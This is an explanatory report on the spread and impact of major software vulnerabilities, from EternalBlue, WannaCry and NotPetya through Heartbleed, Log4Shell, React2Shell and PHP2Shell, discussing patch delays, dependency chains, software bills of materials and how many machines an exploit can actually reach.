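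The flaw was present in versions of Windows from XP to Windows 10. Microsoft released the patch on 14 March 2017, and its *MS17-010* (2017) warned that the flaw could allow remote code execution. Two days later, the US government's computer emergency team issued a notice urging people to install the patch. The notice is now *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

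On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue as part of a large set of attack tools (CISA, *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits*, 2017). The tools came from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft said in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) that it had already fixed the flaws used by EternalBlue and most of the other tools. Ullrich noted in *ETERNALBLUE* (2017) that Microsoft hadn't credited anyone with reporting the flaw. The Washington Post later reported that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft.

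EternalBlue was a zero-day while the agency kept it secret, but Microsoft had patched the flaw by the time the public could download the exploit. WannaCry appeared 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak.

### How far WannaCry reached

WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The White House later said the ransomware had locked more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017).

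Both figures are for a worm that stopped doing damage within a day. Before locking any files, WannaCry tried to contact a certain internet domain and shut down if the domain answered. The domain didn't exist until a researcher known as MalwareTech, from the security company Kryptos Logic, noticed it that evening and registered it. It cost him $10.69, according to PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage*. After that, WannaCry could still break into machines but did nothing once inside.

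Because these machines kept contacting the domain, the company could count them. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) reports about 727,000 internet addresses in two weeks. The company estimated that WannaCry had locked the files on a few hundred thousand machines and had reached another two to three million after the registration. The larger estimate is much less certain. An office can share one address, and a home computer may have several in two weeks, so the company had to make assumptions about how often people restart their machines.

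Estimates of the cost are even rougher. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, wrote that the attack had cost billions, according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’ for the WannaCry Cyber* (2017). In 2018 US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, with conspiracy over WannaCry and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* puts the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, "if not billions".

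China and Russia had the most infections, according to The CyberWire's *The WannaCry ransomware pandemic* (2017), but the best-documented victim is the National Health Service in England. WannaCry locked devices at 34 of the 236 trusts that run its hospitals and other services, and at 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts had disruption without being infected, often because they had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, including at least 139 for patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer. No organisation reported harm to a patient, and according to the authorities none paid the ransom. The government later estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million.

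### What WannaCry needed besides the flaw

Almost every unpatched Windows computer had the flaw, but WannaCry infected only a small fraction of them. To infect a computer, the worm had to reach its file-sharing service, which has little reason to accept connections from the open internet. The National Audit Office found that every infected health organisation had unpatched or unsupported Windows machines, but that properly managed firewalls would have protected even those. The worm could also spread between health service sites through the national network that connected them.

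The exploit also had to work on the victim's version of Windows. When Kryptos Logic tested WannaCry, one Windows XP machine was unaffected and another crashed at random without becoming infected. Early reports had blamed XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014. Windows 7 became infected only after several attempts, and WannaCry stopped trying an address after five. Windows 10 had the flaw too, but this version of the exploit reportedly didn't work on it.

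Two counts of victims indicate that Windows XP played a small part. The security ratings company BitSight found that about two-thirds of victims had unpatched Windows 7, as The CyberWire reported. Wikipedia's article *WannaCry ransomware attack* cites a count by the security company Kaspersky, which found Windows 7 on 98% of affected computers and XP on less than 0.1%. Kaspersky mainly sees its customers' machines, which may explain some of the difference between the two Windows 7 figures. Neither count would include XP machines that crashed, though a crash can be serious in a hospital.

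Code Red II, another worm from 2001, had the same limitation. It infected web servers on Windows 2000 but only crashed those on Windows NT, which had the same flaw.

WannaCry's reach also depended on luck. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England. Health officials thought this was because the worm arrived there earlier in the day, before MalwareTech registered the domain, rather than because of worse security. Kryptos Logic suspects that the worm's domain check was a botched attempt to detect whether a researcher was studying it, since a simulated network may answer for any domain. Attackers then tried to knock the domain offline by flooding it with traffic, which would have made WannaCry dangerous again. Kryptos Logic thinks the worm could have infected tens of millions of machines if the domain hadn't been registered. This is plausible given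 how many were still vulnerable, but the company was also describing the importance of its own work.

### NotPetya

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017, 105 days after the patch. Attackers had broken into the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and sent the malware to the program's users as an update, so it didn't have to search the internet for its first victims. Many businesses in Ukraine used M.E.Doc for their taxes, including the local offices of international companies. From those offices, NotPetya could reach computers on other continents.

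Once inside a company, NotPetya spread using EternalBlue and EternalRomance, two leaked exploits for flaws that the March update had fixed. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others with Windows' normal administration tools. If an administrator had recently logged in to one unpatched computer, NotPetya could use that password on thousands of patched ones. Patching every machine would have stopped the exploits but not the use of stolen passwords, so EternalBlue doesn't account for all of NotPetya's damage.

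NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no way to restore the data, even for victims who paid. On the first day Microsoft counted more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and found infections in 64 other countries. The total was far higher, since the shipping company Maersk alone had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and FedEx lost about $400 million through its European subsidiary TNT. The drug company Merck and the food company Mondelez were also among the main victims. Bossert later confirmed a US government estimate of $10 billion in total damage. In 2018 the US and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack.

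NotPetya therefore seems to have done more financial damage than WannaCry while infecting fewer machines. It got in through a program with a small user base, then did most of its harm through Windows, which nearly every company used. An attacker who wants to reach many companies may need a flaw in common software, but can get into any one of them through a program that few people have heard of.

### Why did fast worms become rare?

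No worm of comparable size used a new Windows flaw in the years after NotPetya, although researchers kept finding flaws that seemed suitable. Some of the reasons are technical and can be described with the growth equation.

Firewalls reduce *N*, because a worm can't infect a machine it can't reach. In 2004 Microsoft began switching on the Windows firewall by default, and home routers normally reject connections that nobody inside has asked for. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, still infected millions of Windows machines, partly through USB sticks and shared folders inside companies. Firewalls also do little to protect a service that has to accept connections from strangers. Operators could block Slammer's traffic because few people needed to reach a database directly from the internet. Moore and colleagues pointed out that blocking web traffic in the same way could do more harm than the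 worm. The flaws that PHP's maintainers fixed in autumn 2026 were in a service that has to accept such connections.

Automatic updates also reduce *N*, the number of vulnerable machines. Code Red, Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya all used flaws that already had patches. If updates remove nine-tenths of the vulnerable machines before a worm appears, the worm has a tenth as many to infect and its infections take ten times as long to double. Windows 10 began installing updates automatically on home computers in 2015, though many companies still test updates first, and hospitals often can't update the computers inside their scanners. Updates also don't help against a worm that uses a zero-day, a flaw that has no patch yet.

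Memory protections, such as the random placement of code in memory that Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista, make each attempt to exploit a flaw less likely to succeed. An exploit that works one time in ten slows a worm as much as removing nine-tenths of its targets. Failed attempts can also cause many crashes, which alerts people.

BlueKeep, a flaw in Windows' remote desktop service, is a useful test of these explanations. When Microsoft released the patch in May 2019, it warned that a worm could use the flaw as WannaCry had used EternalBlue. Two weeks later, almost a million vulnerable machines were still reachable from the internet, more than ten times as many as Slammer is known to have infected. With a perfectly reliable exploit and Code Red's modest rate of 11 attempts per second, a worm would have doubled the number of infected machines about every four and a half minutes, but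 no worm appeared. In November, attackers used BlueKeep to install programs that mine cryptocurrency, but their exploit crashed many of the machines and didn't spread by itself. Firewalls and updates can't explain the absence of a worm, since so many machines were reachable and unpatched. The exploit's unreliability and the attackers' aims probably mattered more.

Worms are a poor way to make money. WannaCry brought in only about $140,000 in ransoms, or less than 50 cents per locked machine. In 2021 a criminal group got into the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline with one stolen password and received $4.4 million. Criminals who choose their victims can work out what each can afford, steal its data first and negotiate, while a worm may lock a bakery's only PC and a hospital's scanner for the same ransom. Worms are even less useful to spies, because an outbreak reveals the exploit and encourages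 people to patch. Intelligence agencies would rather use an exploit quietly, as the NSA reportedly did with EternalBlue for five years.

These preferences probably explain more of the gap after 2017 than firewalls do, but they are less dependable as protection. A government that wants to cause destruction may not mind the attention, as NotPetya showed. It would still need a reliable exploit and enough reachable machines, and both are much harder to get for Windows than in 2003.

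Self-spreading programs returned in 2025 in a form that avoids most of these defences. In September a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the public collection from which programmers download JavaScript libraries. When a programmer installed an infected library, the worm stole the programmer's access keys and used them to publish infected versions of the libraries that person maintained. CISA said the worm had compromised more than 500 libraries, and a new version infected hundreds more in November. Shai-Hulud didn't need a memory flaw or a random search for targets, and a firewall that allows programmers to download libraries would have let it through. It resembled the contagion worm that Staniford and colleagues imagined in 2002, but spread through the libraries.

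## Why was a flaw in the Log4j library so hard to find and fix?

In December 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a logging library for Java programs, led companies and governments to search their own computers for a component that most of them had never chosen. Nobody can send a patch straight to every copy of a library, because the copies sit inside other companies' products. Microsoft, by contrast, could send its patch for the flaw behind WannaCry straight to every Windows computer it still supported. A flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL had caused trouble similar to Log4j's seven years earlier.

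### Heartbleed

In 2012 OpenSSL gained a feature called Heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL used the stated length without checking it against the actual message. Anyone who overstated the length got back up to 64 kilobytes of whatever came next in the other computer's memory, which could include passwords or the private key that proves a website's identity. The flaw, known as Heartbleed, let attackers read memory but not run commands.

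Nobody reported the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL for two years. Then a Google engineer found it on 21 March 2014, and the security company Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April, a coincidence known as a *bug collision*. OpenSSL's developers decided to publish a fix once they heard about the second discovery, and did so on 7 April. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, lists who had advance warning. Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook did, but Cisco, Juniper and the makers of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, did not, although their products contained OpenSSL.

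The researchers began scanning two days after the announcement. Many sites had already installed the fix by then, so the team had to estimate how many had been vulnerable at first. They could calculate an upper limit because fixed servers still offered Heartbeat. Among the million most popular websites, 60% of those with encryption offered the feature, and 91% of these ran web server software that used OpenSSL, so at most about 55% had been vulnerable. For a lower limit, the team used a survey from before the announcement, in which 32.6% of sites supported newer encryption standards that OpenSSL had introduced in the same version as Heartbeat. Of those sites, 72.7% ran the affected server software, so at least about 24% had been vulnerable.

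Large sites reacted quickly. At least 44 of the 100 most popular had been vulnerable, and only five still were after 22 hours. Among encrypted sites in the top million, 11% were vulnerable after two days and 3% after two months, with very little improvement after the first two weeks. Ten networks, most of them hosting companies, had more than half of the vulnerable web servers on the internet. When several of them patched, the worldwide share of vulnerable servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in one day.

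Durumeric and colleagues also found Heartbleed in more than 70 kinds of devices and software packages, including printers, security cameras and a till system for pizzerias. Three weeks after the announcement, they wrote to the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, in two waves so that they could compare operators they had contacted with those they hadn't. The messages increased patching by 47%. Some of these operators evidently didn't know their servers were vulnerable, even though Heartbleed had been in the news for weeks.

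If an attacker had already copied a site's private key, the site needed more than the fix. It also needed a new key and a new certificate, the document that links the key to the site's name, and it had to revoke the old certificate. Of the popular sites that were still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, although 73% of the vulnerable servers got the fix in that time. Of the sites with new certificates, 14% had kept the old key, so the replacement gave them no protection. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) found that replacement was also slow among the top million sites as a whole, where over 73% of vulnerable certificates had not been replaced after three weeks.

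### How a log entry could run code

A programmer can put a placeholder in a log entry, and Log4j will replace it with a value such as the version of Java in use. In July 2013 a volunteer contributed a new kind of placeholder that made Log4j look up a resource through JNDI, Java's standard service for finding resources by name. The resource could be on another machine, and Java could accept program code as part of the answer and run it.

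The flaw was dangerous because Log4j searched the whole log entry for placeholders, including any text that came from a stranger. Suppose an online shop logs the name of each visitor's browser. Visitors can change that name to anything, including text that contains a placeholder. When the shop's server logged such a name, Log4j would contact a machine of the visitor's choosing, and Java could then run the code that the machine sent back. The visitor needed no password. Servers that weren't directly on the internet were also at risk, because a web server may pass text to other systems that keep their own logs.

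In *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026) attribute the flaw, known as Log4Shell, to Log4j's design, since each part of the library worked as intended. Heartbleed, by contrast, was a coding slip, a missing length check. Log4j's developers told the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, that a design flaw of this kind was harder to find with automatic tests, which mostly look for crashes and other obvious errors. The board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) concluded that an expert who knew the risks of JNDI could have spotted the problem in 2013, but the volunteer developers had no such expert to ask.

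Another chance to find the flaw came in 2016, when researchers demonstrated attacks through JNDI at the Black Hat security conference. *The Log4j Incident* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) describes Log4Shell as an extension of that known weakness. But nobody told Log4j's developers that their library gave strangers access to JNDI until five years after the conference.

### A fix that everyone could read

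On 24 November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that maintains Log4j. Apache thought Log4j had too many users for secrecy to be practical, and its volunteers discussed the fix in public from 29 November. They added it to the source code on 5 December and tagged a test version the next day. On 9 December BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted about the flaw on the messaging service WeChat, with a partly hidden picture of an exploit. Reports of attacks appeared on Twitter, and Apache released the official fix on 10 December, earlier than planned.

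Anyone can compare open-source code before and after a change and work out what the change fixes. The Cyber Safety Review Board suspected that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, had found the flaw this way, but couldn't confirm it. Cloudflare and Cisco saw isolated attempts to use the flaw on 1 and 2 December. The Board thought the earliest known activity was probably somebody testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. It found no evidence of other use before 9 December, so most attackers had about a day to exploit Log4Shell before a fix was available.

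Alibaba may have suffered for reporting the flaw. Chinese rules require companies to tell the government about flaws in their own products within two days. News media reported that a ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba because the company told it about the Log4j flaw late. The Board couldn't verify that this was the reason, but it worried that such penalties would discourage *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder keeps a vulnerability private until a fix is ready.

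The official fix was incomplete. Researchers then looked closely at Log4j and found more flaws, and Apache published three more versions by the end of December. Some companies had barely finished one round of updates when they had to start the next.

### How deep was Log4j buried?

Google (2021) searched Maven Central, the main public collection of Java libraries, for packages that depended on the affected code. On 16 December it counted 35,863, or more than 8% of the collection, but that count covered a companion library that later proved harmless. Without it, the count was over 17,000 packages, or about 4%. This is still twice the average for a publicly reported flaw in Maven Central, and the median flaw affects less than 0.1% of packages.

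In the first count, only about 7,000 packages used Log4j directly. The others depended on it only through other packages. In most of the affected packages, Log4j was five levels down the dependency chain, and in some it was nine. The programmers who wrote those packages had no particular reason to think about Log4j.

Other libraries are in the same position as Log4j. Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman (2025) concluded in *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* that a small number of hubs support most projects. They used a map of Maven Central from August 2024 with over 600,000 libraries and 119 million dependency links, but they built their sample around the 5,000 most used libraries, so it was very likely to contain hubs. Many of the hubs are also testing tools, which programmers use during development and usually leave out of the finished product.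 A flaw in one of those would reach far fewer running servers than its number of links suggests.

### One fix, four releases

Suppose a hospital's appointment system uses a reporting library, which uses a search library, which uses Log4j:

appointment system → reporting library → search library → Log4j

If each maker waits for the previous maker's release, the hospital gets the fix only after four releases. The delays below are invented but not unusual.

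| Step | Who acts | Delay | Days since Log4j's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1: Log4j | Apache's volunteers | none | 0 |
| Release 2: search library | its maintainer | 7 days | 7 |
| Release 3: reporting library | its maintainer | 21 days | 28 |
| Release 4: appointment system | the software company | 30 days | 58 |
| Installation | the hospital | 14 days | 72 |

Nobody in this chain is especially slow, but the delays add up to more than ten weeks. If Apache publishes another fix on day 8, the search library's maintainer has to make a second release, and everyone further down the chain has to decide whether to wait for it.

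A fix can also fail to get through the chain if one maker never publishes an update. If each of the three makers after Log4j has an 80% chance of ever publishing one, the fix has only a 51% chance of reaching the hospital this way. With two more libraries in the chain, that falls to 33%. Abandoned libraries are common, and Google found that only 48% of the Maven Central packages affected by earlier critical flaws had been fixed. For Log4Shell, the figure was already 25% by 19 December.

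The software company can shorten this process by naming the fixed Log4j directly in the appointment system. Java's usual build tools search from the top of the tree and use the first version of a library they find, so they will use the fixed version instead of the old one further down. This saves two releases, but the company has to know that Log4j is there and check that the search library still works with the new version. The hospital can't do the same because it receives a finished product.

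Programmers who use npm, the collection of JavaScript libraries, often ask for any recent version of a library instead of an exact one. They then get a fix the next time they build their program, even if the maintainers of intermediate libraries do nothing. Google pointed out that new problems can arrive in the same way, as they did with the Shai-Hulud worm. Java programmers usually name exact versions, which slows the spread of both fixes and new problems.

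Many organisations used workarounds while they waited for updates. Some deleted the one file in Log4j that handled JNDI lookups. Others stopped their servers from opening connections to unknown machines, so Log4j's attempts to fetch the attacker's code would fail. These measures were much quicker than four releases, but only for organisations that knew which machines had Log4j.

### Would a list of ingredients have helped?

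A *software bill of materials*, or SBOM, lists the components in a piece of software. A hospital with an SBOM for every product could quickly search them all for "Log4j". The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having found Log4j with them. Many lists left out version numbers or used different names for the same fields, so computers couldn't search them reliably.

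The tools have improved since then, but they still provide only part of the information needed. Grgic, Maksimovic and Laskov (2026), in *Propagation Model for SSC attacks*, tested four free SBOM (software bill of materials) tools on three projects, with Log4Shell as the test case. The tools could show that a project contained a vulnerable Log4j, but not whether the project ever ran the dangerous part of the library or whether text from an outsider could reach it. Grgic and colleagues also cite earlier research in which 97.5% of the alerts based on these lists of components were false positives, even when the lists were accurate.

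False alarms are a serious problem for a company that gets alerts every day, because its staff will stop reading the alerts. They matter less in an emergency. A company that learns that 40 of its 3,000 programs contain Log4j can check those 40 by hand, even if most turn out to be safe. In December 2021, most companies couldn't have produced such a list.

Many programs still can't be checked. In *What Is Under the Hood?*, Tamanna and Uddin (2026) tried to scan 904 open-source construction industry projects, such as building design tools and site monitoring systems, but the scan worked for only 494 (54.6%). Of those, 80% used at least one component version with a known flaw, and two families of packages accounted for problems in about 70% of the affected projects. Many of these flaws may be unreachable in practice, and some of the components may only be development tools. But the firms on a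 building site change from one project to the next, and each may assume that another is responsible for updating the software they share.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make SBOMs compulsory for most digital products sold in the EU when its main provisions take effect on 11 December 2027. However, the Act only requires SBOMs to list top-level dependencies, the ones the maker included directly. Such a list would have missed Log4j in over 80% of the affected packages in Google's first count.

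A complete list of a program's components can still leave out what determines whether an attack works. In November 2026, Java's developers fixed a flaw in the Java runtime known as Java4Shell. According to CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026), it affects Java 17 and later, but only on servers with certain recent Intel and AMD processors. A component list doesn't show which processor the program will run on. Foojay's *Java4Shell* (2026) traces the flaw from a packaged program to the machine that runs it, to find where vulnerability scanners stop checking. Many products also include their own copy of Java, so a company that updates Java on its servers may still have old copies inside its applications.

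### How much damage did Log4Shell do?

Jen Easterly, the director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, called Log4Shell one of the most serious flaws she had seen in her career, and her agency expected it to affect hundreds of millions of devices. Five days after the flaw became public, Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploit attempts per second.

Hiesgen and colleagues recorded such attempts at four blocks of unused internet addresses, one in the US and three in Europe. No one has a legitimate reason to contact an unused address, so almost anything that arrives there comes from someone scanning the internet. The first attempts came on the evening of 9 December. Scans by security companies and researchers stopped within about a week, just as the malicious ones were peaking. The malicious scans continued in waves throughout 2022 and were heaviest in August and September.

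Singh and colleagues did the same with 209 unused addresses in India until October 2025 and recorded 704,407 connections with attempts to exploit Log4Shell. That total is a poor measure of the number of attackers, because one person with a fast connection can make a great many attempts. Scanners in Poland made 57% of the connections, and in 2023 six Polish addresses were behind 95% of that year's traffic. On 19 and 20 December 2021, a single Russian address sent 80% of the more than 40,000 attempts per day that Hiesgen and colleagues saw at their American block. Neither study could measure successful attacks, because there is nothing to break into at an unused address.

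The Cyber Safety Review Board contacted nearly 80 organisations and experts and looked at classified information to find out how much harm the flaw, known as Log4Shell, had caused. By July 2022 it knew of ransomware attacks, cryptocurrency mining on victims' servers, and use of the flaw by government hackers. But it hadn't learned of any significant attack on critical infrastructure, and it found that attackers had used Log4Shell less than many experts had predicted.

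The Board may have missed many attacks. Few victims had to report them, nobody collected the reports in one place, and many organisations never worked out which flaw an intruder had used. In November 2022 CISA described how Iranian government hackers had used Log4Shell to enter a US federal agency's network months earlier. Spying is especially easy to miss, since a successful spy leaves everything working. But an attack as disruptive as WannaCry would have been noticed even with incomplete records, because hospitals that turn patients away make the news within hours, whether or not a law requires them to report it.

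The response probably prevented a lot of damage. Many organisations had left the WannaCry flaw unpatched for two months, but in December 2021 security staff around the world worked through weekends and holidays to deal with Log4Shell. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks, or about what 16 people work in a year. This delayed other work, including fixes for other vulnerabilities. Nobody has added up the hours spent worldwide, but they may well have cost more than the attacks.

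The flaw was also harder to exploit on a large scale than first reported. Every product logs different text, so attackers often had to work out how to get a placeholder into the log for each one. They had more reason to concentrate on products that many companies ran in the same form. One wave of attacks in January 2022 targeted VMware Horizon, a program that lets employees use their office computers remotely, and the Iranian hackers got in through the same product.

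It is hard to say whether the response or the difficulty of the attacks did more to limit the damage, because defenders fixed the easiest targets first. People who call the alarm exaggerated because little happened are ignoring the response. But the number of copies of Log4j was a poor guide to the number of machines an attacker could take over in a week.

### Four years later

The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. So far this looks right. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, can see which versions of Log4j people download. A month after the disclosure, 43% of downloads were of vulnerable versions, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. SC Media's *vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* puts the share at 13% almost three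 years after the discovery. It was still about 13% in 2025, or 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*.

The 13% figure counts downloads, which SC Media treats as installations. The true share of vulnerable programs could be higher or lower, because a company's build system may download the same library hundreds of times a day, while a server that nobody has touched since 2020 downloads nothing. However, an independent measurement from late 2024 was similar. Contrast Security found vulnerable versions in 12% of the Java applications it monitored, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*. Contrast, which sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in a high number, also reported an average of more than two successful exploit attempts per month against applications without protection.

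The slow chain of releases is no longer much of an excuse for these downloads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* (2025) explains that Sonatype separates flaws that maintainers never fix from those that keep spreading because users don't adopt the fix, which Sonatype calls "corrosive risk". The Log4j flaw is in the second group. Someone wrote an exact version number into a project years ago, the project still works, and the build system keeps fetching that version.

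### React2Shell

In December 2025, another flaw in a shared component, named React2Shell, caused alarm similar to that over Log4Shell. React is a JavaScript library for building web pages, and one part of it, React Server Components, lets a server prepare pieces of the page. This part turned data from browsers back into program objects without properly checking what the data contained, so a single request from a stranger could make the server run commands. The flaw received the highest possible severity score, as Log4Shell had.

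The repair went much faster this time. The researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November, and React's developers published the fix four days later, on 3 December. Log4j's fix had taken 16 days. The flawed code had been in React's regular releases for only about a year, while Log4j's had spread for eight years. Most of the affected sites used it through Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Programmers know whether they have built a site with Next.js, so they didn't need to search five levels down.

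Even so, component lists could miss the flawed React code. Next.js contains its own copy of that code instead of listing React's server package as a dependency, so a tool that looked only for the package could report that a vulnerable site was safe. Next.js needed a separate update, which its makers published the same day.

Amazon saw groups linked to China trying to use the flaw within hours of its announcement. By mid-December Microsoft had found several hundred compromised machines, a serious number but tiny compared with the number of sites that use React. On 5 December Cloudflare changed how its network inspected requests to protect customers from React2Shell, and a mistake in the process disrupted about 28% of its web traffic for 25 minutes. This outage was one of the flaw's most visible effects.

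Java4Shell has had an even quieter start. On 30 November CrowdSec still saw no mass exploitation, and it described the flaw as much harder to exploit than its name suggests. *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported, though, that attackers were already trying to exploit it two days after the fix, and that Cisco, Red Hat, Siemens and others had to work out which of their products it affected. The people who found the flaw had shown that they could take over Jira and Keycloak, two widely used business programs, without a password.

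## How many machines can one exploit reach?

Attackers exploited Log4Shell, React2Shell and Java4Shell on far fewer machines than contained the flawed code. This is normal, because an exploit works only on machines that meet several conditions. The number of exploitable machines can be hundreds of times smaller than the number with the software installed. PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the PHP language runtime, became public in October 2026. It helps show which conditions matter, because about 70% of websites use PHP but attackers had little success at first.

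### From installed base to exploitable share

An exploit works only on machines that run an affected version of the component and that an attacker can reach over the network. Well-managed firewalls, for example, would have kept WannaCry out of English hospitals.

An exploit also works only if the flawed feature is switched on. Among popular sites with encryption, 40% didn't offer the Heartbeat feature, so Heartbleed couldn't affect them. Other settings and the hardware can matter too. Java4Shell, for example, affects only servers with certain processors.

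The exploit also has to work on the machine's particular *build*, the finished program produced from the source code. Two Linux distributors may build the same version of PHP and end up with the same function at different places in memory. Memory randomisation moves the function again when the program starts. An exploit for one build may only crash another, as WannaCry did on some Windows XP machines.

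Defenders can also reduce the number of machines an exploit reaches. Many websites sit behind a filtering service, such as Cloudflare's, which discards requests that look like a known attack. Once a patch exists, every owner who installs it leaves one fewer machine exposed.

The table below follows a hypothetical component installed on 10 million servers. The percentages are illustrative, and each applies only to the machines that met the conditions above it.

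| Condition | Share that meets it | Machines left |
|---|---|---|
| Has the component | – | 10,000,000 |
| Runs an affected version | 90% | 9,000,000 |
| Is reachable from the internet | 60% | 5,400,000 |
| Has the feature switched on | 80% | 4,320,000 |
| Has a suitable configuration | 25% | 1,080,000 |
| Runs a build on which the exploit works | 10% | 108,000 |
| Has no filtering service in front | 60% | 64,800 |
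| Has no patch yet | 50% | 32,400 |

About 0.3% of the machines are exploitable, although no single condition excluded more than 90% of machines. A break-in at 32,400 servers would still be a serious incident. But a worm that searched at random would have 32,400 machines to infect instead of 10 million, so the number of infections would take about 300 times as long to double.

Such estimates are fragile because errors multiply. If the true share in every row were two-thirds of the figure in the table, the answer would be 17 times too high. The conditions also depend on each other, since an owner who neglects patches probably doesn't pay for a filtering service either. If 80% of the unfiltered servers lack the patch, instead of 50%, the attacker can reach 51,840 machines.

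The total also depends on timing. Before a patch exists, the last row is 100% and the total is 64,800. If the filtering services also don't know about the flaw yet, the total is 108,000. The attacker has most control over the row about builds. An attacker who adapts the exploit to work on 80% of builds instead of 10% can reach 259,200 machines, even with filters and patches in place.

### What went wrong in PHP

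PHP limits how much memory each request can use. When a request reached that limit, PHP stopped what it was doing and began cleaning up. If it was halfway through building a data structure, the clean-up code treated the structure as complete and read leftover bytes as real data. An outsider who could influence those bytes could corrupt PHP's memory and eventually run commands on the server.

The other flaw also depended on when an error occurred. A PHP process normally handles many requests, one after another. A fatal error could leave the process holding the address of memory that had belonged to an earlier request. A later request could put new data in that memory, and PHP would treat the data as its own.

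Both flaws were in PHP itself, so a site could be vulnerable even if its own code had no mistakes. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz showed they could run commands without logging in on servers with WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three popular systems for building websites. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) also describes a way to read a PHP server's memory whatever application it runs. Like Heartbleed, this could reveal passwords and keys.

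PHP now finishes the current step before it stops a request that has used too much memory. According to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, this fix touched 390 files because code throughout PHP assumed the old behavior.

### Early signs

In 2004, the researcher Stefan Esser found the first serious flaw related to PHP's memory limit. He thought his exploit was too dangerous to release, according to *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* by Calif, a security company that later helped discover PHP2Shell. In 2020, somebody reported that PHP could run out of memory while handling certain long inputs and then fail to delete temporary files. Few people paid attention, since leftover files are usually just a nuisance.

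The next sign came in 2024, when PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the auditors' findings, a PHP developer noticed the memory problem and suspected that it might be exploitable. PHP's security team worked out several possible repairs, but some would break existing programs and others would require changes to many of other people's extensions. The team made decisions by consensus, had few people who knew this part of PHP well, and had no proof that the flaw was exploitable. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

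The team knew that nearly every PHP server had the flaw but thought the exploitable share might be zero. That was a reasonable guess in 2024, but a single good exploit could overturn it.

On 30 July 2026 Calif began to audit PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme focused on widely used open-source code. Calif didn't expect to find anything critical, because others had already examined PHP with AI. The PHP Foundation had arranged a scan with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos earlier in the year. Within days, questions based on Esser's old work led Calif to an exploit against WordPress. Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*.

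Calif reported the flaw on 11 August, and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. Wiz followed on 24 August. OpenAI credits Wiz with finding both flaws independently, so this was a bug collision, as happened with Heartbleed. OpenAI's report is weaker evidence of a collision, since Calif was working in OpenAI's programme and using its model.

People noticed the problem before AI did, but nobody proved it was exploitable until three groups did so in August. Tzadik and colleagues say the exploit required a long chain of steps at the edge of what human researchers could manage, and that AI models made it practical. Wiz sells security products and has an interest in a dramatic story, but PHP's own experts failed for two years to find a working attack, which supports this part of it.

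### The broken embargo

PHP published the fix 71 days after Calif's report, compared with 16 days for Log4j and four for React. Until then, the people who knew about the flaws kept them secret under an *embargo*, an agreement not to publish before a set date. OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others used the time to prepare protection for customers who couldn't patch immediately. Wiz thanks nine companies for such work, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Akamai.

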